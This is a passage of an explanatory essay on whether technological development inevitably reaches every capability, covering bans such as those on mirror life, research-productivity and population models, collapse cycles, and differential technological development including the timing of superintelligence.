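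But progress elsewhere may still make a technology easier to develop, and the reasons for restraint may weaken or be outweighed. American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers gained nothing by designing quieter aircraft. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, and in June President Trump ordered the regulator to replace the speed limit with noise standards. Belgium's parliament voted in 2003 to phase out nuclear power but reversed the decision in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy supplies a more urgent concern.

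Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: the technology took a long time to develop and yielded nothing profitable along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the technology. Many more people have a reason to keep developing a technology that sells at every stage.

### Stopping mirror life before it exists

In most of these cases, people stopped something they had already built or begun to build, but biologists are now trying to stop mirror life while it is still hypothetical. Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we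 should avoid creating it*, they feared that immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Several of them had previously hoped to make such an organism.

Nobody can confirm these fears without creating the organism. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay that accompanied the warning, concedes that the danger might be small, or that mirror life might be impossible for some unknown reason. The geneticist George Church initially told a journalist in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, but he later signed the warning.

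Official bodies responded quickly compared with the cases above. In January 2025 the British government convened experts, who recommended that regulators clearly separate mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself, according to the science advice note *Mirror life*. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, confirmed that some scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The Straits Times reports that in July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The most recent international meeting was in Singapore in late September. There is still no binding global ban, and many existing restrictions do not cover privately funded research.

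Several conditions favour restraint on mirror life. The people who know most about the subject are leading the effort, as Berg and his colleagues did in 1974. No company sells a mirror organism, and making one would have hardly any practical benefit. There is also some time left, as Glickstein (2026) suggests in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years.

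Much of the research leading towards mirror life is useful for other reasons. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and doctors already treat dialysis patients with a drug built almost entirely from mirror-image amino acids. Biologists who have no interest in mirror life are getting better at building artificial cells, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that more powerful AI could shorten the remaining work considerably. Bostrom expects indirect progress of this kind to end the neglect of a technology. Even if all deliberate work on mirror organisms stopped, the chance of someone inventing them in a given year would still rise, because the last step would become easier each year. Many scientists want to prohibit that last step but disagree about how much of the earlier research to restrict.

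A single failure with mirror life could also matter far more than it did with gene editing. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND's researchers therefore want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, including rivals, because secret work on defences could start the race that everyone needs to avoid. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who helped write the original scientific report on mirror life, likewise told AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed.

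Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect people to acquire the know-how to create mirror life eventually. If people acquire it but never use it, the conjecture still holds, since it does not require use. Even if they never acquire it, a defender could say that mirror molecules had supplied everything important. The success of the campaign against mirror life would therefore be very good news, but it would provide little evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

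### How long restraint lasts

Averaging only the restraints that have ended would underestimate how long a typical restraint lasts, because it leaves out some of the longest cases. The table has nine restraints, excluding Japan, where people slowed a technology but did not stop it. Five have ended, after an average of about 17 years, if the rule against heritable editing is counted as ending when He Jiankui broke it. The other four are still in force, so their final lengths are unknown, but they have already lasted about 200 years in total.

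Statisticians handle this by counting all the years in which a restraint could have ended. The nine cases add up to about 286 years with five endings, or one ending every 57 years. If every restraint had the same constant chance of ending each year, 57 years would be the best estimate of the average length, more than three times the first answer. The cases are too few and too different for the figure to be reliable, but the comparison shows that counting only failed bans makes restraint look more short-lived than it is.

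A record of restraint, however long, cannot show that the restraint will last forever. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in the 29 years since scientists announced Dolly the sheep. If the chance had been 10% a year, a wait this long would have had a probability of only about 5%, so a chance much above 10% is unlikely. But a chance of 0.1% a year would produce 29 years without a clone 97% of the time, compared with 100% if cloning were never going to happen, so the record can hardly distinguish between the two. At 0.1% a year, somebody would almost certainly clone a person within 10,000 years. Another three centuries without a clone would make a constant chance above 1% a year unlikely, but would not rule out 0.1%.

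Defenders of the conjecture can therefore always answer "not yet", but that answer is little help to anyone deciding whether a ban is worthwhile. Grace complains that people who discuss slowing a technology often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Suppose that without restrictions the chance of somebody creating a mirror organism would settle at 5% a year, and that a good international agreement would reduce it to 0.5%. The agreement would not affect whether the conjecture is true, but it would lengthen the average wait from 20 years to 200 and reduce the chance of it happening during an 80-year lifetime from 98% to 33%.

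Delay matters just as much when the technology is beneficial. Grace estimates that strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide during the decades when American regulators blocked vaccine trials. If their rule delayed a vaccine by only five years, and that vaccine would prevent a fifth of those deaths, the rule will have caused half a million deaths.

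## How a surviving civilization could stop developing technology

Bans on single technologies allow other research to continue. A civilization could also survive while developing no new technology, because it ran out of researchers, its culture turned against new things, or its rulers forbade them.

The conjecture would still hold if governments permanently ended all development, because its continuation condition would not be met, but it would be false if they allowed other research while keeping anyone from ever learning to slow ageing by any route.

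People who wanted to live longer would hardly care which of these happened, because in both cases policy would have determined whether they got the capability, not just when.

### Research that yields less and less

Development might fade simply because research stops paying off. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by splitting economic growth into two factors:

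*growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.*

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year. Research effort had risen 23-fold over the same period, yet growth had slowed somewhat. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated that research productivity halved every 13 years. They found similar declines in research productivity for most crops and for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. Engineers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

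The exponent β measures how steeply research productivity declines. Each time productivity doubles, the percentage growth per researcher falls by a factor of 2^β. The working paper puts β at about 3.4 for the whole American economy, so after each doubling it takes about ten times as many researchers to sustain the same growth rate. For computer chips, β is only 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, not because good ideas were unusually scarce.

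These figures concern percentage growth. If a plant-breeding team of constant size adds 1.5 bushels an acre every year, growth falls from 1.5% to 1% as the yield rises from 100 bushels to 150, so by this measure the breeders have become less productive. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The conjecture requires only that people keep gaining capabilities, however slowly.

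There is also new evidence against the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied American firms over four decades in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity held fairly steady, but average growth not explained by patents declined. If they are right, something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing growth, which would favor the conjecture. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, though, and firms can file more of them without inventing more.

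Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, diminishing returns alone would only delay completion. If β is 3, productivity grows by 1% a year today, and the number of researchers stays constant, then productivity doubles in about 233 years and doubles again about 2,100 years from now. That is very slow, but productivity has no upper limit. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* likewise accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone stops growth.

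### Running out of researchers

Technology does reach a ceiling if the number of researchers keeps falling. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that most growth models assume a constant or rising population, although women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. He worked out what these models imply if the world's population shrinks for good.

Write *A* for productivity relative to today's, so that *A* is 1 now, and use it as a stand-in for useful knowledge. Let *g* be its present growth rate and let population fall at rate η, so that a fraction *e*^(−η*t*) of today's population remains after *t* years. If research effort falls in step with population, and research gets harder with exponent β, the growth rate at time *t* is

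*(1/A) dA/dt = g · e^(−ηt) · A^(−β).*

Multiplying both sides by *A*^β and integrating from today gives

*(A^β − 1)/β = (g/η)(1 − e^(−ηt)).*

As time passes, *e*^(−η*t*) shrinks towards zero, so *A* approaches

*(1 + βg/η)^(1/β).*

With *g* at 1%, η at 0.5% and β at 3, this is the cube root of 7, or about 1.91, so productivity would never quite reach twice today's level.

| Years from now | Population left | Productivity if population shrinks | Productivity if population is constant |
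|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 37% | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| 500 | 8% | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.91 | 3.14 |

For the first century, a population shrinking by 0.5% a year gets almost as far as a constant one. But it hits a ceiling, because all the research it will ever do equals what a constant population does in 200 years at today's level. Similarly, if the yearly chance of an invention falls fast enough, the chances add up to a finite sum.

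Jones's own formula is slightly more general. It has another exponent, λ, because doubling the number of researchers may less than double their output, and it reduces to the formula above when λ is 1. He also assumes a faster population decline in his example, 1% a year. The ceiling is then about 1.6 times today's level with β at 3 and λ at 1, and about 1.9 times with β at 2 and λ at ¾. These figures match his statement that incomes would end up 60–90% higher than now. If research did not get harder, the ceiling would be 2.7 times today's level with λ at 1. The shrinking population therefore creates the ceiling, and the increasing difficulty of research lowers it.

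Jones does not offer this scenario as a forecast, and it can't describe a civilization that survives forever. Eight billion people declining by 0.5% a year would be down to one person in about 4,560 years. Long before that, the population would have to stop shrinking or die out. If it settled at 80 million, or 1% of today's level, productivity in this model would keep growing without limit, but very slowly. It would take roughly another 3,500 years to reach twice the present level and 190,000 to reach four times.

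The model assumes that nothing is forgotten. If a constant population of today's size lost 0.1% of its productivity every year through forgetting, new discoveries would eventually only replace what was lost, and productivity would level off at about 2.2 times today's. At the same rate of loss, the productivity of a population of 80 million would fall to less than half of today's level. Jones mentions that knowledge could be lost but suspects that modern ways of storing it will remain effective. A plateau caused by forgetting could last as long as the population did, but it would not clearly refute the conjecture. The conjecture requires only that people obtain each capability, even if they later lose it, and researchers would continue to make discoveries during the plateau.

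Governments could try to raise birth rates, but Jones finds that they might act too late. Parents in his model don't count the benefit that everyone else gets from their children's ideas, so they have too few children. A planner who counted it would encourage larger families, and population and incomes could then grow forever. But if the planner took over after productivity growth had dropped below about 0.1% a year, the best policy would be to let the population dwindle. By then, people would have so much knowledge relative to their numbers that a few more children would add very little to it. This result depends on the model's assumptions about what the planner values, and a real government might want more people for other reasons, such as defence or pensions.

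### What automated research would change

Jones names automation and artificial intelligence as one way growth could continue despite a falling population. Research effort in his equation would then no longer depend on the number of people. If machines did only as much research as 1% of today's population does, but kept it up indefinitely, the effect would be the same as keeping 80 million people, and the ceiling would disappear. If machine research instead grew by a steady 3% a year, productivity growth would settle at that rate divided by β, or 1% a year, whatever happened to the population.

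This way out works only if a small population, or the machines themselves, can maintain the large industry needed to build and power the machines. The conjecture requires only that technologies be invented, but this way out would also restore economic growth only if research is what holds growth back. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the findings of Fort and colleagues leave the slowdown in growth unexplained, and until someone explains it, more researchers of any kind might produce more inventions without restoring growth.

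### A pause of several centuries

The economist Robin Hanson expects a falling population to interrupt innovation well before it threatens survival. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that innovation slows because people try the easiest ideas first, but that a richer and more knowledgeable world finds new ideas more easily. These effects have roughly cancelled out for most of history, he argues, so the number of innovations depends on how much the economy is growing, and a shrinking economy should produce few.

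In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson suggests that world population will peak in about thirty years and that innovation will then "grind to a halt" until well after birth rates recover, plausibly many centuries later. He makes an exception for a world that develops cheap human-level AI before the decline goes too far. His peak comes earlier than the one the United Nations projected in 2024, which was in the mid-2080s.

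Hanson expects the decline to be temporary. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will repopulate the world, much as Christians with large families came to dominate a declining Rome. Jones raises the same possibility and notes that ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. Even for a small group, this would not take long on the conjecture's timescale. If 1% of people belonged to communities that grew by 1% a year while everyone else declined by 0.5% a year, those communities would be the majority after about 300 years.

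This reply depends on children keeping their parents' habits, and many people from large families have small families themselves. It also explains only how the population would recover. The communities Hanson has in mind tend to be wary of outside influences, and some reject much modern technology. He observes that they lose little by resisting innovation when nobody else is innovating either. Ten billion people who disapproved of research might do less of it than Switzerland does today. But such a world would have to keep every community from doing research permanently, and even a tiny dissenting minority of ten billion people would include many potential inventors.

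### Opposition to new technology

Whether dissenters succeed depends on who opposes them. Mokyr argues in *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) that societies normally resist new technology and that long periods of creativity are the exception. New techniques destroy the value of somebody's skills or equipment. The losers are often few, organised and angry, while the winners are mostly consumers who each gain a little. The losers can rarely stop a new technique through market competition, so they turn to laws, licences, strikes or arson.

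Opponents of a technology have sometimes blocked it for a very long time. In 1551 Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, and did not repeal the law until 1809. People who gain from one invention can also oppose the next. The scribes' guilds failed to stop the printing press in the 1460s because its benefits were too obvious, but printers then formed their own guilds, which Mokyr says kept printing technology frozen until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to prevent Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

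Opponents who worry about danger or morality, rather than their own incomes, can be just as effective. Mokyr thinks that hostility to technology in Britain's schools, together with resistance from trade unions, helped the country lose its technical lead after 1850, although he does not claim that this was the main cause. He also argues that strong resistance discourages people from inventing in the first place. If he is right, counting the machines that rioters smashed understates the effect of resistance, because it leaves out the machines that were never designed.

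Yet in most of Mokyr's cases the technology moved elsewhere. French armourers fought Honoré Blanc's attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts, and the method became known as the American System. Barthélemy Thimonnier met similar hostility in France when he invented a sewing machine, which also flourished in America. The cloth industry declined in the English counties where workers resisted machinery most successfully. Mokyr adds that free trade weakened opponents of new technology in Victorian Britain because they could not keep out foreign competition.

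In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worried that a worldwide stagnation could last for centuries or longer. But he thought that if the world still contained many different societies with changing cultures, one of them would probably restart growth eventually. His argument is weaker if the world's cultures become more alike.

Suppose each society has a 1% chance per century of returning to research, and that one such society is enough to restart development everywhere. With 20 independent societies, stagnation has about a 13% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 5,000. With a single worldwide society, those chances are 90% and 61%. Even the single society would almost certainly return to research within 100,000 years unless its chance of doing so kept falling. Cultural resistance would therefore have to be uniform across the world and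 continually renew itself to last.

### A government that never falls

A world government might deliberately lower that chance. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century ended for reasons that might not apply to such a government. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China relaxed their rule after Stalin and Mao died, under successors who wanted less control. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer, richer neighbours for its subjects to envy. Better surveillance could help it find opponents, and longer lifespans could postpone the problem of succession. It could also let technology stagnate, since no rival would overtake it. In Caplan's personal judgement, there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last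 at least another 1,000.

Stopping for a thousand years would still only delay new technology. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do essentially all the work people do, would make much longer control feasible. Human institutions' goals change because their members die and are replaced by people who want something different. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally, keep many copies, and regularly compare them to correct any errors. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, they thought it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

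That might be long enough to count as permanent, because the government would only have to outlast the energy and materials that people would need to develop what it had forbidden. But the three writers claimed only that such technology would make this kind of institution possible, not that anyone would set one up or choose stagnation as its goal.

Such a government could end all development, but it would have reasons to allow some. New diseases and exhausted mines would create problems that old knowledge could not solve, and rulers might want better medicine for themselves. A government that permitted research in general but permanently blocked one important capability by every route would be the clearest counterexample to the conjecture. To recognise every attempt to develop the capability, however, the government might need experts or machines with the knowledge to produce it. A defender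 of the conjecture could then say that the civilization had obtained the capability and was merely refusing to use it.

### Why Bostrom doubts a permanent plateau

Bostrom discusses deliberate abandonment of technology as one explanation for a plateau, in which humanity survives but its technology permanently levels off before reaching maturity. He thinks anyone who proposes this explanation must explain how enough people come to oppose development when research now seems so hard to stop, and how their decision takes effect everywhere, so that no country or underground movement continues the work. They must also explain why nobody reverses the decision for tens of thousands of years.

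He adds that the tools that could make the decision permanent might themselves transform human life, a difficulty that applies directly to governments run by AI. If rulers used mind control or total surveillance to keep everyone opposed to new technology, the result might be so unlike human life up to now that he would call it "posthuman" rather than a plateau. This is partly a matter of definition. A civilization could be posthuman in his sense and still never develop hundreds of important capabilities, so the objection supports his forecast about the human condition much better than it supports the conjecture.

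Bostrom concludes that a permanent plateau is relatively unlikely, and less likely the longer the period considered. He makes a partial exception for a very stable political system that has much greater powers of surveillance and control and for some reason prefers to keep things as they are. He thinks a plateau in such a world could be somewhat easier to sustain than a cycle of collapse and recovery, because nothing needs to change.

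### Endless collapse and recovery

In that cycle, which Bostrom calls recurrent collapse, an advanced civilization falls, people eventually rebuild it, and it falls again at about the same level. Historians have proposed many causes of past collapses. Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure until the burden of the extra complexity outweighs its benefits. Jared Diamond stressed environmental damage, such as deforestation and exhausted soil. Every collapse on record was local, and other societies survived. A worldwide collapse would leave no society unaffected, although Bostrom finds it hard to imagine one that humanity lived through but could never recover from.

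Few causes could keep the cycle of collapse and recovery going forever. The cause would have to strike every advanced civilization, including those that knew about the earlier collapses and tried to prevent another, without ever killing everyone. No known cause of collapse works precisely enough to keep civilization within such narrow limits.

Each cycle also brings a chance of escape, either upwards into lasting development or downwards into extinction. If that chance were 5% per cycle, the probability of 100 cycles without an escape would be about 0.6%. The pattern could continue forever only if the chance fell towards zero quickly enough, which Bostrom sees no reason to expect. Rebuilders might even find it easier to escape upwards if they inherited books and ruins, though it would be harder if their predecessors had burned the most accessible fuel.

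Whether an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would refute the conjecture depends on what "effectively cease" means. If it means stopping for good, the condition that development not cease would hold, because development would always resume. People would still never obtain the more advanced capabilities, so the conjecture would be false. If a collapse that wipes out most knowledge counts as ceasing, the condition would fail every time and the cycle would not refute the conjecture. Bostrom made an exception for the collapse of civilization in his Oxford talk, which suggests that he would choose the second reading, but the wording in his essay permits either.

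## Why timing and order matter if everything arrives

If development continues and skips nothing important, people will eventually have the most dangerous technologies and also whatever defences against them are possible. The two may come in either order, decades or centuries apart. For example, Spanish ships reached the Americas in 1492, and smallpox and other imported diseases then killed a large share of the people living there. Edward Jenner did not vaccinate anyone against smallpox until 1796. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and notes that Chinese texts describe inoculation against smallpox as early as 1549.

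### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom first proposed differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For nanotechnology, he thought defences should be in place before many independent powers could build self-replicating weapons, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. When he restated the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), he also included technologies that protect people from natural disasters.

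In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for governments and research funders. They distinguish three classes of technology that reduce the risk from another technology. Coal power can illustrate all three. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as when a power station captures its own carbon dioxide. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the risky one, as when a sea wall protects a city from rising water. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do.

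The boundaries between these classes are loose. Sandberg's example of defensive technology is car safety equipment such as seat belts, which could also count as safety technology because they are part of the car. But the classes are useful because each needs different people to cooperate. A city can build a sea wall without asking the owners of power stations, while a safety technology works only if the owner of the risky technology installs it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks against unauthorised use, but according to Sandberg, resentment in the armed forces delayed this for many years.

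### The gap between a danger and its defence

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 20 and brings a 1% chance of catastrophe every year until a complete defence arrives in year 50. The chance of surviving the 30-year gap is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The table shows how different policies would change this chance.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
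| No change | Year 20 | Year 50 | 30 years | 74% |
| Everything ten years later | Year 30 | Year 60 | 30 years | 74% |
| All progress at half speed | Year 40 | Year 100 | 60 years | 55% |
| All progress at double speed | Year 10 | Year 25 | 15 years | 86% |
| Defence 25 years sooner | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 years | 95% |
| Danger 35 years later | Year 55 | Year 50 | None | 100% |

Real defences are seldom complete. If the defence only cut the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, people would have a 69% chance of surviving the first century after the danger arrived if the defence came 30 years later, and a 90% chance if it was already in place.

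A defence also has to be in use before it counts as having arrived. Quantum computers may one day break most of today's encryption, and in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published encryption methods designed to resist them. Although these methods appear to be a rare case of the defence coming first, a spy can record messages sent with the old methods now and decrypt them later. If organisations need ten years to switch and their messages must stay secret for 15, a quantum computer in 20 years would expose the last messages sent the old way five years too soon. The mathematician Michele Mosca has used this calculation to argue for switching early.

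The table also contains an argument for speeding up technology in general, since doubling the pace of all progress halves the gap. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In its model, large organisations have the newest capabilities and use them for protection, and small ones, some of them hostile, get the same capabilities *T* years later. If capabilities grow at a yearly rate *g*, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of

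*(1 + g)ᵀ.*

With a lag of 20 years, large organisations have 22% more capability than small ones when *g* is 1%, and 81% more when it is 3%. Faster science therefore helps the defenders, even if it produces more weapons than protective tools. If AI immediately gave small organisations half of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the lead would shrink to 10% when *g* is 1% and 29% when it is 3%, so faster growth would still increase it.

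This holds only if the large organisations are the defenders, which is doubtful when the threat is a government's own weapons programme. The model also measures safety by a ratio, but if one successful attack would end civilization, people might prefer a world with few weapons and few defences to one with many of both.

Another argument for speeding up technology in general is that progress has usually made people better off and better able to cope with problems. *Differential technological development*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's version of this argument and replies that progress is limited. If technology has a ceiling, speeding everything up mainly means reaching the same final state sooner, whereas changing the order can affect whether people survive to reach it. But the reply leaves out the possibility that greater speed could mean fewer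 years of danger on the way.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a danger like the one in the table a state risk. It comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent in that condition. Asteroid impacts are a state risk for any civilization that can't deflect them, and nuclear war is one for as long as hostile states have large arsenals. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Moving through the transition faster doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, which Bostrom illustrates with a minefield, where people gain little by running across.

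State risks are a reason to hurry towards a safer condition, while step risks are often a reason to prepare first. Suppose a new technology would end every state risk but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if people introduce it today. Each year of preparation removes 5% of the remaining step risk, and meanwhile other dangers cause a catastrophe with a probability of 0.2% a year. After a delay of *t* years, the chance of surviving both is

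*0.998ᵗ × (1 − 0.2 × 0.95ᵗ).*

The chance of survival is 80% with no delay, 86% with a ten-year delay, and highest, at 90%, with a 33-year delay. Beyond that, waiting adds more risk than the extra preparation removes. The chance falls to 82% with a delay of 100 years and to 67% with a delay of 200 years, which is worse than not delaying at all. If the risk from other dangers were 1.5% a year instead of 0.2%, any delay would make survival less likely.

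*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that AI is probably the largest step risk, so delaying it another year might help even if people could not slow other dangerous technologies. It advises against delaying AI for centuries, because AI safety research would yield less and less, and somebody might meanwhile develop another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

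The best delay also depends on whose survival counts. Around 0.75% of people alive today die each year, so ordinary death is also a state risk for them. If the technology in the example would also prevent deaths from age and disease, adding this death rate to the other dangers would shorten the best delay from 33 years to about five. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines timing from the point of view of people already alive, and explicitly leaves aside which date would be best for humanity's long-term survival.

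### Superintelligence before or after nanotechnology

Bostrom's main example of choosing an order involves superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, both of which he considers dangerous. In 2002 he argued that people should want superintelligence first. A superintelligent AI could advise on policy, and it could develop nanotechnology quickly, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology should perhaps come first if the safest route to superintelligence is to copy human minds into computers, because it would make the copying much easier.

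Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance of survival is 80%.

But putting superintelligence first may mean getting it sooner, with less time to prepare. If people used the extra years before a later arrival to halve its risk to 10%, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the original order would be slightly better. Bostrom gave this consideration much more weight in 2014. He still thought superintelligence could reduce other risks, but also that a later arrival would allow more progress on controlling it. The argument for either order therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time.

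### Who is ready, and who gets there first

Timing can matter even when the order stays the same. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms without realising it, and chemists in Berlin did not identify the reaction until December 1938. If Fermi had understood his results, the later inventions might have followed in the same order, but governments, including Germany's, would have had four more years before the war to work on a bomb.

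*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers when such work is most valuable. One reason to wait is that people see a threat more clearly as it gets closer, so early work may address the wrong problem. But early work can set the course of a field before it becomes hard to change, and it gives people time to improve their skills and recruit others. If a field starts with 50 researchers and doubles every four years, it has 200 after eight years and 1,600 after 20. Some work also has to happen in sequence. If doctors must follow volunteers for two years to see whether a vaccine lasts, doubling the number of doctors won't shorten the trial to one year.

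A delay is useful mainly if people can act during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how quickly to let a new technology spread, allows for harms becoming harder to remedy as use grows. If researchers had a 10% chance a year of finding a remedy while few people used the technology, but only a 2% chance once everyone did, the average wait would rise from ten years to 50. Slowing the spread would then give researchers more years before use became widespread, and a better chance of finding a remedy in each of them.

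However, protection does not necessarily fall behind when technology changes faster than regulators can react. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, or developers may hold it back until further controls are ready. Protection falls behind only if the demands on safeguards grow faster than the safeguards do.

Delay also changes who makes the decisions, and the change may not be for the better. Ord's *Broad Timelines* compares AI that transforms the world in 2028 with AI that does so in 2035. In 2028 the American president, the leading companies and the main technical methods would probably be much the same as today. By 2035 all of them could be different. The public might want much stricter regulation, but American export controls might also have pushed China to build a better chip industry, and people who warned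 about AI might have lost credibility because the disaster they predicted had not happened.

### Speeding up defence

Many recent proposals emphasize speeding up protective technologies more than slowing dangerous ones. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. His examples included cleaner indoor air to reduce the spread of disease, more secure software, and tools that let social media users correct misleading posts. He also favoured defence for the political reason that people who can easily protect themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland, have less need to submit to a powerful protector.

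In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin also considered what governments could do if defence was developing too slowly. One option was to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, for example by using chips that stop working unless international bodies renew their permission every week.

The best evidence that people can speed up a protective technology comes from solar power. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the price by about 89%. By subsidising panels that were still too expensive to compete, governments made them cheap sooner. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago considers renewable energy one of the most profound examples of differential technological development. But this substitute arrived long after people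 had begun to warm the climate.

Sandberg thinks that adding money for protective research will usually meet less resistance than taking money away from risky research. Protective work also needs fewer people to agree. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a useful project, the chance that at least one does is 89%. By the same arithmetic, if ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of ignoring a ban, the chance that at least one does is 40%. But a funder can only start a project. Somebody also has to buy the result, and markets often pay little for protection that mainly benefits strangers. Nielsen therefore sees the problem as how to align a liberal society's institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development.

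Some researchers want to apply the approach within AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people can collect the necessary data and pay for computing power before the market would, bringing forward AI applications that improve forecasting, help rivals reach agreements or speed up safety research. This could change the order in which applications arrive even if the underlying AI models arrived on the same dates.

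A competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives an idea of what such applications can do. In the final in August 2025, AI systems built by seven teams found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and repaired 43 of them. The teams agreed to publish their systems so that anyone could use them to make software safer. An attacker could use the same systems to find flaws and exploit them instead of repairing them.

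### Why the order is hard to change

On dual use, Bostrom argued that advances which help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them. In software, the balance between attack and defence depends largely on whether owners install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. *Beyond Defensive Technology* looks for technologies that would work only when used for defence. Some come close, such as air filters, which are of little use in an attack, but many do not.

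People are also poor at predicting which technologies will be dangerous. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg, who tells both stories, accepts that such forecasts are often unreliable but thinks some are fairly easy. Physicists could tell that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. The effects of a technology are also easier to foresee when it improves gradually or spreads slowly.

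Shared prerequisites limit the choice further. Nobody could have developed defences against internet attacks before there was an internet. In other cases, work on the safer technology may lead to the more dangerous one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether people should promote copying human minds into computers as a safer alternative to designing AI from scratch. He worries that partial success would teach engineers enough about the brain to build AI loosely based on it, which might be less safe than either. Supporters of a technology therefore need to consider what else it would make easier before they speed it up.

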